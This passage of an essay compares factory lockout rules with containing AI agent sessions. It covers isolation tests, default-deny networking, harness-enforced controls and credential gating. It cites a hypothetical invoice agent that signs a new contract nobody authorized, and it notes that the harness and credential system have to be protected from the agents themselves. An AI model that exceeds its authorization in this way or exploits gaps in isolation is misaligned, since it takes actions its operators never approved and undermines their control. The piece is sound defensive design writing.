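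Lockout stops production, but an agent has to keep running. In this respect, an agent session is more like normal factory production, where OSHA relies on guards instead of lockout. Any connection that stays open can cause harm. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's payment limits, but nobody authorized it to sign a new contract. No isolation check would catch this, because the payment connection is supposed to work.

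Operators can reduce the problem by separating preparation from action. The migration agent does useful work on invented data, and an administrator makes the live change. The invoice agent could prepare payments for existing orders and leave new commitments to a person. Some jobs, such as restoring a failed hospital system, are harder to divide. They need limits on each action and close supervision, and the comparison with lockout is little help in designing either.

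**No test covers every network path.** A press may have three energy sources, and a mechanic can test all of them, but a computer can try to contact billions of addresses, each in thousands of ways. The isolation has failed if even one forbidden connection opens, yet an operator who tries ten connections and sees none open has learned about only those ten. Someone may also change a setting after the test.

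The best approach is to block all connections by default and allow only a short list. The operator can then examine each permitted service, including whether it can pass requests or data elsewhere, and test the general block by trying to reach a few forbidden addresses. This leaves much less to check, although a flaw in the firewall or a permitted service could still go unnoticed. Repeating the test during long sessions and comparing the results with network logs would catch some later changes, much as a mechanic must keep checking a line where pressure can build up again.

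Agent operators also have an advantage over factories because a software harness can enforce the steps that people skip. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require.

A company can limit the damage when developers bypass the harness by keeping live credentials in a separate system that issues them only to sessions that have passed the isolation test. An agent on a personal laptop would then have no live credentials to misuse, unless someone had saved them there earlier. The company would also have to protect the harness and the credential system from the agents themselves, and have someone other than the operator review any change to the test.
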